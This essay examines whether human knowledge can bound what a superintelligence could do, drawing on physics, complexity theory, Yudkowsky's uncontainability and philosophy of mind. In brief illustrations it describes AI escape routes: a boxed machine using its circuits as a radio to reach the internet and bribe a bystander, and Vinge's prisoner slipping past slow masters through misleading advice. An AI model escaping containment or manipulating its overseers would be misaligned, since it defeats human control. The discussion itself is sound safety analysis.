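# Whether human knowledge can set limits on what a superintelligence could do

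## What it means to bound a superintelligence's abilities

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking that matters. To estimate how dangerous such a system would be, people need some idea of what it could do, and they disagree about whether present human knowledge can provide that. One person might say that a superintelligence could not send a message faster than light, because physics forbids it. Another might ask how anyone knows that our physics is complete. *What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible*, an answer written for newcomers to AI safety, includes both arguments. It gives the laws of physics as the only hard limit, but notes that extensive observations also supported Newton's theory of gravity before physicists found conditions in which it failed. A superintelligence that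 found a similar gap in today's theories might do things that we now believe impossible.

The two speakers may not mean the same thing by "physics". A superintelligence could not break the true laws of nature, but that is true by definition and doesn't tell us whether any particular feat is possible. To judge whether faster-than-light messages are possible, we need known physics, meaning the theories that physicists have tested and now accept. The dispute is about how far known physics might differ from the true laws in ways that matter. The essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* expresses confidence in known physics, saying that a superintelligence may understand physics better than we do but "very likely won't overturn laws already known".

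### Upper and lower bounds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence is the most widely used. As quoted in Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, it covers a mind whose thinking far surpasses that of people "in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom allowed that such a mind might think faster than people, combine many lesser minds, or think in a qualitatively better way. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets a higher bar. It requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Systems that excel at only one thing, such as the Go program AlphaGo, meet neither definition.

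An upper bound is a claim that a superintelligence could do no more than some stated thing, and a lower bound is a claim that it could do at least some stated thing. The light-speed claim is an upper bound. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for a lower bound on speed of thought. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. If a machine needed a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one neural spike, then at a billion operations a second it could do the work of a million spikes a second, 10,000 times the neuron's rate. The argument needs no new physics, since the transistors already exist, but it does depend on the guess of a thousand operations being about right. It also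 covers only how fast a mind could run, not how anyone would build one.

One workable method is enough to establish a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, but establishing an upper bound requires ruling out every method of doing more, including methods nobody has thought of. Gaps in human knowledge therefore threaten upper bounds much more directly, though a lower bound can still fail if the proposed method turns out not to work. Yudkowsky has proposed, as a lower bound, that a hostile superintelligence would build microscopic diamond-like machines that replicate on solar power. The post *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* asks a specialist in the relevant experiments whether anyone has grounds to think such machines are feasible.

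### Four grounds for saying "it could not do that"

People call things impossible on very different grounds, and how far we can rely on such a claim depends on its grounds. The four below are in rough order, with the most secure first.

The strongest kind of bound is a proved theorem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. A superintelligence running on an ordinary computer would face the same limit. Only the theorem's scope is open to argument. A machine could still give the right answer for a great many individual programs. Extending the theorem from computers to all physical devices also requires an assumption about physics, that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can simulate every physical process. Genewein and colleagues call that assumption widely accepted,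 though not undisputed.

A tested physical law, such as the rule that no signal can travel faster than light, comes next. Its support comes from observations, which cover only the conditions people have examined.

Unproved conjectures are a less certain basis for limits than tested laws. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that P does not equal NP, which would mean that for some problems a computer can check an answer quickly but cannot find one quickly. Much of the case for this is that able people have searched for fast methods for decades and found none, but their failure is partly evidence about their own abilities. A stronger related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, had similar support until October 2026, when an OpenAI system refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*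 (2026).

The bottom rung is a judgement about engineering, cost or time. Here the thing in question breaks no law, but somebody thinks that it would take too long or cost too much. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives a worked example. Luuk argues that a superintelligence in need of new physical technology would have to run experiments, and that no amount of intelligence shortens an experiment. In Luuk's simulation an agent picks hypotheses to test from a pool in which a fraction *r* would lead to progress. A number β between 0 and 1 stands for the agent's intelligence. With probability β the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random, so the chance of a productive pick at each step is

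β + (1 − β)*r*.

When productive hypotheses are very rare, *r* is close to zero, and the advantage of one agent over another approaches the ratio of their β values. An agent with a β of 0.9 can then be at most nine times as fast as an agent with a β of 0.1. Luuk also ran an agent that always chose perfectly. It needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one.

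These figures depend heavily on what Luuk put into the model. The length of a test stays the same however intelligent the agent is, so the roughly hundredfold gap between the slow and fast settings was mostly built into the assumptions. The ninefold ceiling comes from placing the ordinary agent at 0.1; if it were placed at 0.009, the same formula would give a ceiling of a hundred. Nor can an agent in the model invent a quicker test or work out the answer from existing data. That may be a fair picture of how chemists and drug developers work now, but a critic of upper bounds would dispute that it applies to a superintelligence doing chemistry. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion to Luuk's without a simulation. It argues that fears of an all-powerful superintelligence look exaggerated, partly because meaningful data come from people acting in the world with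 instruments, and computing power cannot replace that activity.

Writers often list different kinds of limits together. Genewein and colleagues' table of what they call the fundamental limitations of a superintelligence includes the halting problem, the speed of light, P versus NP and the time it takes to build things. They warn that these limits do not make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could do something concrete, such as cure ageing or simulate a full human brain.

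As the warning suggests, the most secure limits on the ladder tend to rule out the fewest things people fear. *Resources for Chapter 6*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, lists "even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics" among the objections their book answers. Someone can fully accept this and still worry about an engineered virus, since viruses break no laws of physics. The claim that would reassure them, for example that nobody could get from a design to a working pathogen within a month, belongs on the bottom rung. The blog post *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* makes a related point. It concedes that no intelligence can override physical law, then describes how Trevor Rainbolt looked at a photograph of nothing but blue sky and correctly guessed that it was taken in Indonesia.

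A limit can also be real but lie too far above human ability to matter. Sotala considers an argument that intelligence is only so useful because the world is unpredictable. Small errors in a weather model grow as the forecast reaches further ahead, and each extension of the forecast may require exponentially more measurements and computation, so past some point a more intelligent forecaster gains little. Sotala accepts that this limit exists but replies that its existence is no reason to think humans are anywhere near it. In the 2016 draft of the paper, Sotala concluded more strongly that in practice the limits of prediction seem to set hardly any meaningful upper bound on what AI could do.

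### Unknown unknowns

In his memoir *Known and Unknown*, former US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld uses the term "known unknowns" for gaps in knowledge that we know exist, such as the exact extent of Iran's nuclear programme. "Unknown unknowns" are gaps that we do not know exist. His example is the attack of September 11, 2001, in which nineteen hijackers used airliners as missiles.

Whether P equals NP is a known unknown. Anyone can state the question, and a forecaster can put a probability on each answer. An unknown unknown is a possibility that nobody has thought of, so a forecaster can't assign it a probability. We can't give a current example, because naming one would make it a known unknown. Whether a possibility is an unknown unknown also depends on whose knowledge we mean. In Rumsfeld's own case, the hijackers knew their plan, and a superintelligence might be familiar with possibilities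 that no human has thought of. Philosophers call having such gaps limited awareness, or unawareness. Steele and Stefansson remark in *Beyond Uncertainty* that it seems at first sight to resist any systematic treatment.

Rumsfeld first met a version of the phrase in the late 1990s, on a commission that studied the threat from ballistic missiles. Its members worried that when some intelligence briefers had no information about an activity, they inferred that it had not happened and would not happen. Some other countries' missiles proved more advanced than the analysts had thought. We risk the same mistake if we place something beyond a superintelligence's abilities only because we know of no way to do it.

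### Begging the question

Critics of upper bounds often go further and accuse the people who set them of begging the question, which means using a premise that only someone who already accepts the conclusion would grant. Suppose two friends disagree about whether a used-car dealer is honest, and one says, "He must be, he told me so himself." The dealer's word is evidence only to someone who already trusts him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry gives a more serious example. Everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but not everyone agrees that capital punishment is murder, so someone who argues that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder is assuming the point in dispute.

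The encyclopedia classes begging the question as an epistemic fault rather than a logical one. The conclusion follows from the premise, and the premise may be true, but the argument gives a doubter no reason to accept the conclusion. Suppose somebody argues that a superintelligence could not do a certain thing because known physics excludes it, and the listener doubts that known physics is complete. If the argument begs the question, it should not persuade this listener, but that does not show that a superintelligence could do the thing.

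### The three claims, and who needs an answer

One objection to bounding a superintelligence's abilities is that it might know facts we lack, so using present human knowledge to set an upper bound begs the question. A reply is that any positive account of powers beyond the known limits also relies on human concepts, and so deserves no more trust than the limits themselves. A further claim is that our ignorance of possibilities nobody has thought of should change our estimates of the risk.

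*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the best-known form of the objection, in which an agent uses facts unknown to us to make plans we would not recognise as workable even if we saw them. A person can accept this and still reject the claim about humility, for instance by arguing that possibilities nobody has thought of might help the defenders as much as the attacker.

Forecasters need to estimate the limits on AI because their models have to include them. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes ceilings on how efficient hardware and software can become, and growth slows as each approaches its ceiling. The modeler has to choose these ceilings. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies equations in which AI capability rises to infinity within a finite time, and expects some conceptual or practical limit to stop the real process first.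 The height of that limit matters a great deal, because if capability levels off only after rising by many orders of magnitude, the equations could describe most of the growth.

The answer affects which rules policymakers write. Luuk recommends that governments and companies focus on restricting what AI agents may do and what secret knowledge they can reach, rather than how intelligent they are, partly on the grounds that slow experiments would hold a superintelligence back in the meantime. A government that adopts the recommendation for that reason is relying on a limit from the bottom rung of the ladder, and Luuk grants that this limit offers less protection where the work is purely digital.

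Safety researchers have to decide which dangers to plan for. Sotala observes that a system able to take control before any human could react calls for a very different approach from one that improves gradually over decades and never gets far past the human level. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the dangers to prepare for, and adds "technologies we haven't yet concretely anticipated". A research group can hire virologists to work on bioweapons, but it is much less clear whom to hire for unanticipated technologies, or how much of the budget they should get.

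## The argument that we cannot set limits, and the charge of begging the question

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He called this event a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had run into the problem first, because they try to write specific stories about what technology may do, and more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge himself had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two after the event, and he gave one, the rise of humankind.

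The image of a wall conflates two kinds of ignorance. We might be unable to predict which plan a superior mind will choose, or we might be unable to say that any outcome is beyond its reach. A critic of upper bounds has to show that we are ignorant about outcomes, but most of the arguments by Vinge and later writers are about plans.

### Ordinary and strong uncontainability

If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move, you could play at least as well as it does by making the move you predicted it would make in your position. Anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue therefore cannot predict all its moves. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean unpredictability and treats it as the classic way for an agent to be cognitively uncontainable, meaning that we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our minds. *Advanced agent properties*, on Arbital, the reference website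 that also carried Yudkowsky's essay, summarizes this by saying that the AI "can do things we didn't think of". Even a program that is worse than people overall may surprise them if it searches among options that they find hard to think about.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) turns the chess example into a short proof. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as a system more intelligent than any person. The proof shows that nobody could predict every decision exactly. Some decisions could still be predictable, such as a chess program's reply when it has only one legal move, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions could still do better than chance. The proof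 also applies only to actions, not to results. Deep Blue's developers knew that it would try to win, even though they did not know where it would move each turn.

Uncontainability also depends on the setting. In Yudkowsky's example, a novice playing a strong chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. In tic-tac-toe, a person can anticipate the play as well. There are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares, and people can learn to play perfectly. Even the most intelligent player possible can do no better than draw against someone who has learned to do so.

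Yudkowsky notes, however, that a machine that plays tic-tac-toe is also a physical object. If it could use its own transistors as a radio transmitter, it might get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. *Real is rich* gives a probability of at least one third that a superintelligence is cognitively uncontainable to us, unless its options are as simple as those of a machine that only reports what standard set theory can prove. The figure is meant to make a vague claim definite and does not come from data.

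In all these cases the weaker party may know every relevant fact and still fail to find the winning plan. Under strong cognitive uncontainability, introduced earlier, the agent also knows facts that we don't. Yudkowsky imagines people in the eleventh century who want to cool their house. They would understand a proposal to run cool river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner. An air conditioner pumps a fluid around a closed loop. A compressor squeezes the fluid as a gas, which heats it, and the hot gas then releases heat through an outdoor coil and turns to liquid. The liquid passes through a narrow valve into a lower-pressure part of the loop, where it evaporates, becomes cold and absorbs heat from the indoor air. Someone who doesn't know how pressure affects temperature has no reason to expect any of this from a drawing of pipes.

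*Strong uncontainability*, a companion essay that moves the story to the tenth century, adds that even a person who happened to imagine the exact blueprint would not expect it to work. Somebody would first have to tell them about pressure and temperature, and how electricity can drive a compressor.

Yudkowsky's householders see only the sketch, with no explanation or demonstration. Seeing the machine run on a hot day would probably have convinced them. The definition therefore covers only plans that we would fail to recognise in advance. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether a superintelligence would also have plans that we could not understand even after seeing them work and hearing them explained.

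### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky used the air conditioner again in a reply to François Chollet, creator of the machine-learning library Keras. Chollet had complained that people who expect an intelligence explosion think intelligence gives its holders "almost supernatural capabilities". In the reply, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017), Yudkowsky called this "a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee". He argued that people in 2017 could solve problems by methods that people in 1517 would not have recognised as solutions, because the methods depended on laws nobody knew then. He wrote that one could metaphorically call this magic, although nobody in 2017 had done anything supernatural.

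Scott Alexander tells another version in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. A chimpanzee that has climbed a tree might feel sure that humans can't reach it, because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. Alexander attributes the story to "speculators" answering people who think some of the feats predicted for AI might be physically impossible. The speculators say that everything looks physically impossible to someone not intelligent enough to work out how to do it.

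None of these writers lays out a formal argument, but together their points suggest one:

1. A superintelligence could find plans that we can't think of or predict.
2. Some of these plans would depend on facts we don't know, so we would not recognise them as workable even if we saw them.
3. When we judge that a superintelligence could not bring about some outcome, we do so by going through the plans we can think of, in the light of the facts we know, and finding none that works.
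4. So for any outcome we rule out, there may be a workable plan that we have missed or would not recognise.
5. So human knowledge cannot set an upper bound on what a superintelligence could do.

Step 1 follows almost directly from the definition of a superintelligence, as the chess example shows, but Step 2 assumes more. As far as anyone knows, people in 2017 were not born more intelligent than people in 1517, but they had inherited five more centuries of experiments. *Strong uncontainability* treats this as a point in the critic's favour, since people of the tenth century could not have contained people of the twentieth, even though both belonged to the same species. If accumulated knowledge alone can create such a gap, greater intelligence might create a wider one.

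But the gap between 1517 and 2017 came from facts that people learned in between. To be as far ahead of us, a superintelligence would first have to learn facts that we lack, either from data we already have or from new experiments. If it needed experiments, it might face the delays that Luuk's simulation assumes. Step 2 is therefore more plausible for a superintelligence that has had years to do research than for one that has just been switched on.

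### Plans and outcomes

Step 3 is the weakest part of the argument, though it describes the chimpanzee well enough. The chimpanzee has considered climbing and jumping, knows of no other way up, and wrongly concludes that nobody can reach it. Here, unlike in the chess example, a weaker mind rules out an outcome that a stronger one can bring about. Some claims about AI have the same basis. An engineer who has blocked every escape route they could think of may say that a program can't escape from a computer with no network connection, and could be wrong for the same reason as the chimpanzee.

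People can also rule out an outcome without listing plans, and step 3 is false of such judgements. In chess, a bishop moves only diagonally, so a bishop that starts on a light square always stays on light squares. A novice who understands this knows that Deep Blue will never use that bishop to capture a piece on a dark square. The novice does not need to foresee any of Deep Blue's plans, because the reasoning applies to every legal sequence of moves. Mathematicians call a feature that no permitted move can change an invariant. Physicists similarly use the conservation of energy to reject any machine that would put out more energy than it takes in, without studying its blueprint.

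The air conditioner is a good test of the difference, because it obeys laws that already held in the eleventh century. It cools a house by moving heat outdoors. The outdoor coil gives off more heat than the indoor coil takes in, because the energy that drives the compressor also ends up as heat, so an air conditioner running in the middle of a sealed room would warm the room. The air conditioner refutes any eleventh-century scholar who claimed that no house could ever be cooler than the nearest river. But a scholar who claimed that no machine could keep cooling a room forever without putting the heat somewhere else would have been right, and no later invention has got around that limit.

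A critic can reply that neither scholar had good grounds, so nobody at the time could have known which of them to believe, and that we may be no better placed now. *Strong uncontainability* lists this among the critic's main arguments, with the question "what makes us think we're the first generation" to have the true laws in mind. The question is serious, but it changes the argument. Step 3 was about plans we fail to think of, and the critic is now saying that the laws we rely on may be false. The stories about the chimpanzee and the air conditioner give little support to that claim, because neither the chimpanzee nor the people of 1517 had a carefully tested law that the helicopter or the air conditioner later broke. The critic needs evidence about how often well-tested laws have failed, and in what way.

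Alexander also includes an answer to the chimpanzee story, in which his "sober people" suggest that the step from chimpanzee to human may have been a one-time gain, since people can at least imagine starships that they cannot build. Alexander felt he was getting real evidence on the question only when he watched o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, guess where photographs had been taken. He gave it old personal pictures with the hidden data removed. One showed some rocks and the flag of an imaginary country, and o3 correctly placed it near Gorak Shep in Nepal. It wrongly placed a close-up of a Michigan lawn in the Pacific Northwest.

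The experience slightly calmed him, because o3 seemed to rely on clues that people can understand, such as vegetation, the colour of the sky and types of rock. A handful of photographs can't settle what a superintelligence would do, but in at least this case, what had looked impossible to an untrained observer turned out to be a familiar method used very well.

### When an appeal to physics begs the question

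Suppose someone argues that known physics excludes a feat, that nothing can do what known physics excludes, and that a superintelligence therefore could not do it. The critic will reject the second premise. If the only reason to believe it is that physics is complete, the critic can fairly say that the argument begs the question, because the critic and the arguer disagree about whether physics is complete. Someone who is asked why the laws would bind a superintelligence and answers only that they are laws also begs the question.

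The second premise, however, is much stronger than it needs to be. Hardly anyone thinks physics is complete; physicists have no accepted theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics, for example. But to exclude a particular feat, we need only good reason to think the relevant law holds in the conditions where the feat would take place. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of turning lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals. Chemists have observed the rules of chemistry very precisely and know how they arise from the behaviour of molecules. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, and chemical reactions rearrange only the electrons outside the nucleus. We can therefore believe that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent could not make gold this way.

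That argument does not beg the question. Chemists collected the evidence without taking any view about superintelligence, and someone who expects a superintelligence to have enormous powers can examine and accept it. A premise supported this way may still be wrong, but a critic has to find a fault in the evidence or a reason to think it doesn't cover the case. The limit on chemical reagents rules out only chemical methods of making gold from lead. Physicists can change one element into another by altering its nucleus, so a medieval sceptic who said that nobody would ever make gold from lead by any means would have claimed too much.

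The same essay finds some evidence against faster-than-light travel in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of other civilisations in a universe that seems large and old enough to contain many. If civilisations could travel faster than light to places they had never visited, many more of them could have reached us, and their absence would be harder to explain. This evidence doesn't depend on the theory of relativity, so it should carry some weight even with a person who thinks relativity is mistaken. *Strong uncontainability* rightly calls such evidence weak. If no other civilisations exist, their absence is no evidence of how fast anyone can travel. The argument also bears mostly on feats we could notice from far away, unlike a new way to design a virus.

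The critic may object that people have made their observations only under certain conditions, that a superintelligence might create others, and that assuming the laws still hold there assumes the point in dispute. Some feats would take place in ordinary conditions, where the objection has little force. For the rest, we do have to reason from cases that people have examined to cases that they haven't. But so does the critic, who argues that we are probably wrong about what is possible because earlier generations were. If every such inference begged the question, the critic's would too. The evidence becomes weaker as we move further from tested conditions, which should lower our confidence in a limit but doesn't make the argument circular.

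The charge is most damaging against a claim that rests only on our failure to think of a method. Someone might say that a superintelligence could not get from a design to a working pathogen within a month because no laboratory has ever done it. This assumes that present methods are close to the best possible, and a person who expects a superintelligence to find much better ones has no reason to agree. To answer the charge, the speaker would need separate evidence that some step must take longer, such as a measured limit on how quickly the relevant cells can grow. The charge applies more often to the claims about engineering, cost and time at the bottom of the ladder than to the claims about physics, at which critics often direct it.

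### Hempel's dilemma

The philosopher Carl Hempel raised a similar problem for physicalism, roughly the view that everything is physical. Physicalists need to say what they mean by "physical". If they mean whatever today's physics describes, physicalism is probably false, because today's theories are likely to change. Eighteenth-century physicists, for example, believed that a fluid called caloric carried heat, but later physicists rejected the idea. If physicalists mean whatever a final and correct physics would describe, we don't know what their view is. *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* (2025) describes the content of such a future theory as "currently indeterminate or circularly defined".

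We face the same choice when we set a limit on superintelligence. We can base it on known physics, which makes it informative but possibly false, or on the true laws of physics, which makes it certain but tells us little. Someone who says that physics forbids faster-than-light signals may switch between these two meanings of "physics" without noticing, taking the ban from today's theories and the certainty from the true laws. The limit then seems both certain and informative, although neither meaning makes it both.

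The dilemma doesn't show that the limit is wrong or even doubtful, because almost any claim about the world may be false, and what matters is how likely that is. We could also use "physics" more narrowly, to mean what today's theories predict in the range of conditions where measurements have confirmed them. A later theory would have to give nearly the same results in that range, or existing measurements would contradict it. Einstein's theory of relativity replaced Newton's mechanics, for instance, but their predictions are nearly the same for thrown balls and, for most purposes, for the motions of planets.

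The 2025 paper's title refers to an optimistic meta-induction, which is a way of reasoning about the fate of scientific theories. A pessimistic meta-induction concludes that present theories are probably false because many past ones turned out to be. An optimistic one expects what has survived earlier changes of theory to survive later ones. Both can be partly right. Physicists dropped the idea of caloric, but its supporters' measurements of how much heat it takes to warm water remained good. It therefore matters whether a proposed limit on superintelligence depends on measurements or on a theoretical idea that physicists might drop.

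Even the narrower sense of "physics" does not guarantee every limit. A new theory can agree with all the old measurements and add possibilities where nobody had measured, as nuclear physics did for the energy available from ordinary matter. New theories can also remove possibilities, as relativity did when it ruled out the faster-than-light signals that Newton's mechanics allows. Someone can therefore know that physics will change without knowing whether the change will give a superintelligence more options or fewer.

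### Ceilings and floors

People use known physics both as a ceiling, to argue that a superintelligence could not do something, and as a floor, to argue that it could. Let *K* be the set of feats that known physics allows, and *T* the set that the true laws allow. Someone who uses all of known physics as a ceiling assumes that

*T* ⊆ *K*,

or in words, that nothing is possible unless known physics allows it. Someone who uses it as a floor picks a particular feat in *K* and assumes that it is also in *T*. If there are undiscovered laws that make more things possible, *T* has members outside *K* and the ceiling fails. The feat that the other person picked is still possible.

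In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue from the speed of transistors that minds could run 10,000 times faster than ours. They describe today's transistors as a lower bound on "one aspect" of what is physically possible. They suppose that hundreds of transistors represent how strongly a neuron is firing, and that each of the thousand operations per spike affects the next in ways that no hard-wired circuit could shortcut. They consider this assumption very generous, though they are not estimating how much computing it would take to simulate a neuron in chemical detail.

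Neither a person who doubts that physics is complete nor one who doubts that machines could ever think so fast has reason to reject the transistor speeds, which engineers have measured. Both can accept the premise, so the argument doesn't beg the question against either of them. This is why Yudkowsky can consistently rely on known physics here and question it when others use it to set upper bounds. The argument could still fail for other reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares leave out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. They know of no consensus on how many transistors that would take, and say only that they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand steps in sequence, since biological computation tends to run in parallel. A neuroscientist might dispute that, but the dispute would be about brains and circuits rather than whether the argument begs the question.

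Despite the opaque wall, Vinge also set a lower limit on what a superintelligence could do. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. One day for the masters would be more than 2,700 years for the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner, over years of their own time, could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. The argument assumes only a human mind, a great deal of time, and masters who listen to the advice.

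A floor can also be mistaken because the physics behind it is wrong. A follower of Newton might have argued, from the best physics of the time, that a rocket with enough fuel could reach any speed. Relativity shows that this is false. The argument would not have begged the question, since someone who doubted the conclusion might still have accepted Newton's laws. The transistor argument is stronger because engineers have already built the transistors.

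Forecasts about superintelligence often combine a floor with a ceiling. In a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would begin to spread through space in a growing sphere at "a substantial fraction of the speed of light". The predicted spread is a floor. By giving the speed as a fraction of the speed of light, Bostrom also seems to accept a ceiling from relativity, even though he was arguing that we can foresee a good deal about what a superintelligence would do. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, was more explicit. He thought it ridiculous to say that we could make no useful predictions about a world dominated by AI, and proposed starting with the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities.

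Engineers who want to keep an AI inside a sealed computer have to set limits on what it could do, because they need to know that it has no way out. *Strong uncontainability* asks whether the highest probability anyone could reasonably assign to having contained an AI, if it is allowed no rich means of communication, is "more like 20% or 80%". Some of the remaining doubt is about unknown physics, and some is about known physics that the engineers might fail to apply, such as the laws that allow a circuit to act as a radio transmitter, which have been in textbooks for more than a century.

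## Whether powers beyond human concepts can be described at all

People who defend upper bounds on a superintelligence reply that their critics extrapolate from human concepts. When critics describe powers beyond the known limits, they say that a superintelligence would think faster than people, build smaller machines or be more persuasive. Speed, size and persuasion are human concepts, applied here beyond the range in which anyone has observed them. Yudkowsky's microscopic diamond machines, for instance, combine features of bacteria, diamonds and solar panels. Defenders also extrapolate when they assume that a law tested in some conditions holds in others, so they argue that the critics' descriptions deserve no more trust than the proposed bounds.

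*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* describes what an AI might do by using human feats as a guide. It cites Joaquín Guzmán, who ran a drug empire from prison, and Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator who talked two armed bank robbers into surrendering by phone. One commenter suggests picturing a superhero who can copy the abilities of anyone he sees and use any number of them at once. Another objects that this seems to "assume most of the conclusion", because nobody has shown that an AI would have that ability. Others doubt that intelligence explains the feats, since Guzmán had money, connections and guards he could bribe.

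The reply is right that nobody can describe anything except in concepts they have. But an astronomer who predicts next year's eclipses and an astrologer who predicts next year's marriages both use human concepts, and both reason from the past to the future. We trust the astronomer more because astronomers have a much better record. We should likewise compare a bound with a story about exotic powers by looking at the evidence for each, and a well-tested law will usually have more. The defender also gains little by arguing that the two are equally unreliable, because then we wouldn't know what a superintelligence could do, which is roughly what the critic said.

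People draw two conclusions from the reply. The weaker one is that specific stories of exotic powers deserve little confidence. The stronger one is that talk of powers beyond our concepts is empty, so the critic hasn't made a claim that anyone needs to answer.

Simple arithmetic supports the weak conclusion. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of working given that the earlier ones did, the whole story has about a one in three chance of coming true. A superintelligence needs only one story to come true, and twenty independent stories with a 5% chance each would give a 64% chance that at least one does. But the stories are unlikely to be independent. If all twenty require the AI to design new molecules with hardly any experiments, and that is impossible, they all fail.

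### Truths that we could never grasp

The strong conclusion resembles the view that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel attacked in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, explains that "could" allows for learning. A person who has never seen snow may be unable to conceive of it falling, but could learn to. Something is beyond us in Nagel's sense only if a mind like ours could never come to conceive of it without a dramatic improvement in its faculties.

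Nagel also set out the argument for the view he was attacking. When we talk about things we could never conceive of, we can use only very general ideas, such as existence and truth. Supporters of the view say that these general ideas "cannot reach any further than our more specific ideas" of the kinds of things that can exist. If they are right, the phrase "a power that no human could conceive of" has no content.

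In response, Nagel described people whose mental age stays at nine. There are truths they will never understand, and the rest of us know some of them. One of these people could presumably say "there are truths that none of us will ever understand", and would be right, even without being able to give an example. Nagel also imagined beings as far above us as we are above those people.

Edward finds this too quick, because it explains why Nagel's position seems natural but does not answer philosophers' objections to it. Edward prefers a different example, in which a child who knows how to play chess sees a player resign. The child asks why and learns that the other player could have forced checkmate in four moves. Both players explain how and demonstrate on the board, but the child can't follow, and tests show that the child will only ever understand simpler cases. The child doesn't lack any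 concept, because the explanation involves only kings, moves and other things every chess player knows.

A child can understand that a player could have won a game in four moves without understanding how. A superintelligence could leave us in the same position. We might have a word for everything in its plan and still be unable to see why the plan works. A person can therefore grasp what somebody is able to do without grasping how they do it, and the critic of upper bounds needs to assume only this.

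Some truths may also require concepts that we can't form. In his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if it could never form the concepts needed to grasp it. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though electrons exist. McGinn thought that consciousness has an ordinary natural explanation, but that people are closed to whatever property of the brain provides it.

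McGinn also imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It could never form the idea of an atom, so it could not understand an explanation that mentions atoms. But it could notice the events that such an explanation covers and wonder about them. McGinn compares this mind's situation with John Locke's view that the true science of matter would always be beyond us, and says that Locke now seems to have been wrong. People can misjudge the limits of their own understanding as easily as the limits of what is possible, and McGinn accepts that a long history of failure to explain consciousness does not prove that we never will.

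McGinn was writing about explanations and experiences, and applying his view to powers requires a further argument. On his account, people can't conceive of what a bat experiences when it echolocates. They can still measure how far away the bat detects a moth and be sure that the echo won't return faster than sound travels. If a superintelligence knew truths that people could never grasp, some might give it new abilities, but others might not.

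### A language that nobody could translate

The best philosophical support for the strong conclusion is Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), which attacks the idea that other minds might understand the world through concepts wholly unlike ours. Davidson points out that people who claim to have found such differences describe them in familiar language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, argued that Hopi and English were too different to be "calibrated" with each other, but used English to convey what sample Hopi sentences meant.

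Davidson connects having concepts with having a language. If we can translate what someone says, we share their concepts, so a being with wholly alien concepts would have to speak a language that we could not translate at all. For these concepts to describe the world, most of what the being said would also have to be true. Davidson doubts that we understand what "true" means in such a case. The logician Alfred Tarski had proposed a test for any theory of truth. For each sentence *s* of a language, the theory must imply a statement of the form

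*s* is true if and only if *p*,

where *p* is a translation of *s* into our own language. Thus the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. For a language that we can't translate, we have nothing to put in place of *p*. Davidson concludes that we cannot make sense of a set of concepts that is "largely true but not translatable".

Adding an interpreter may not get round this problem. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they seemed to tell us so, we would have reason to wonder whether we had understood them. An engineer who relies on one AI system to explain the plans of a more advanced one might have a similar worry.

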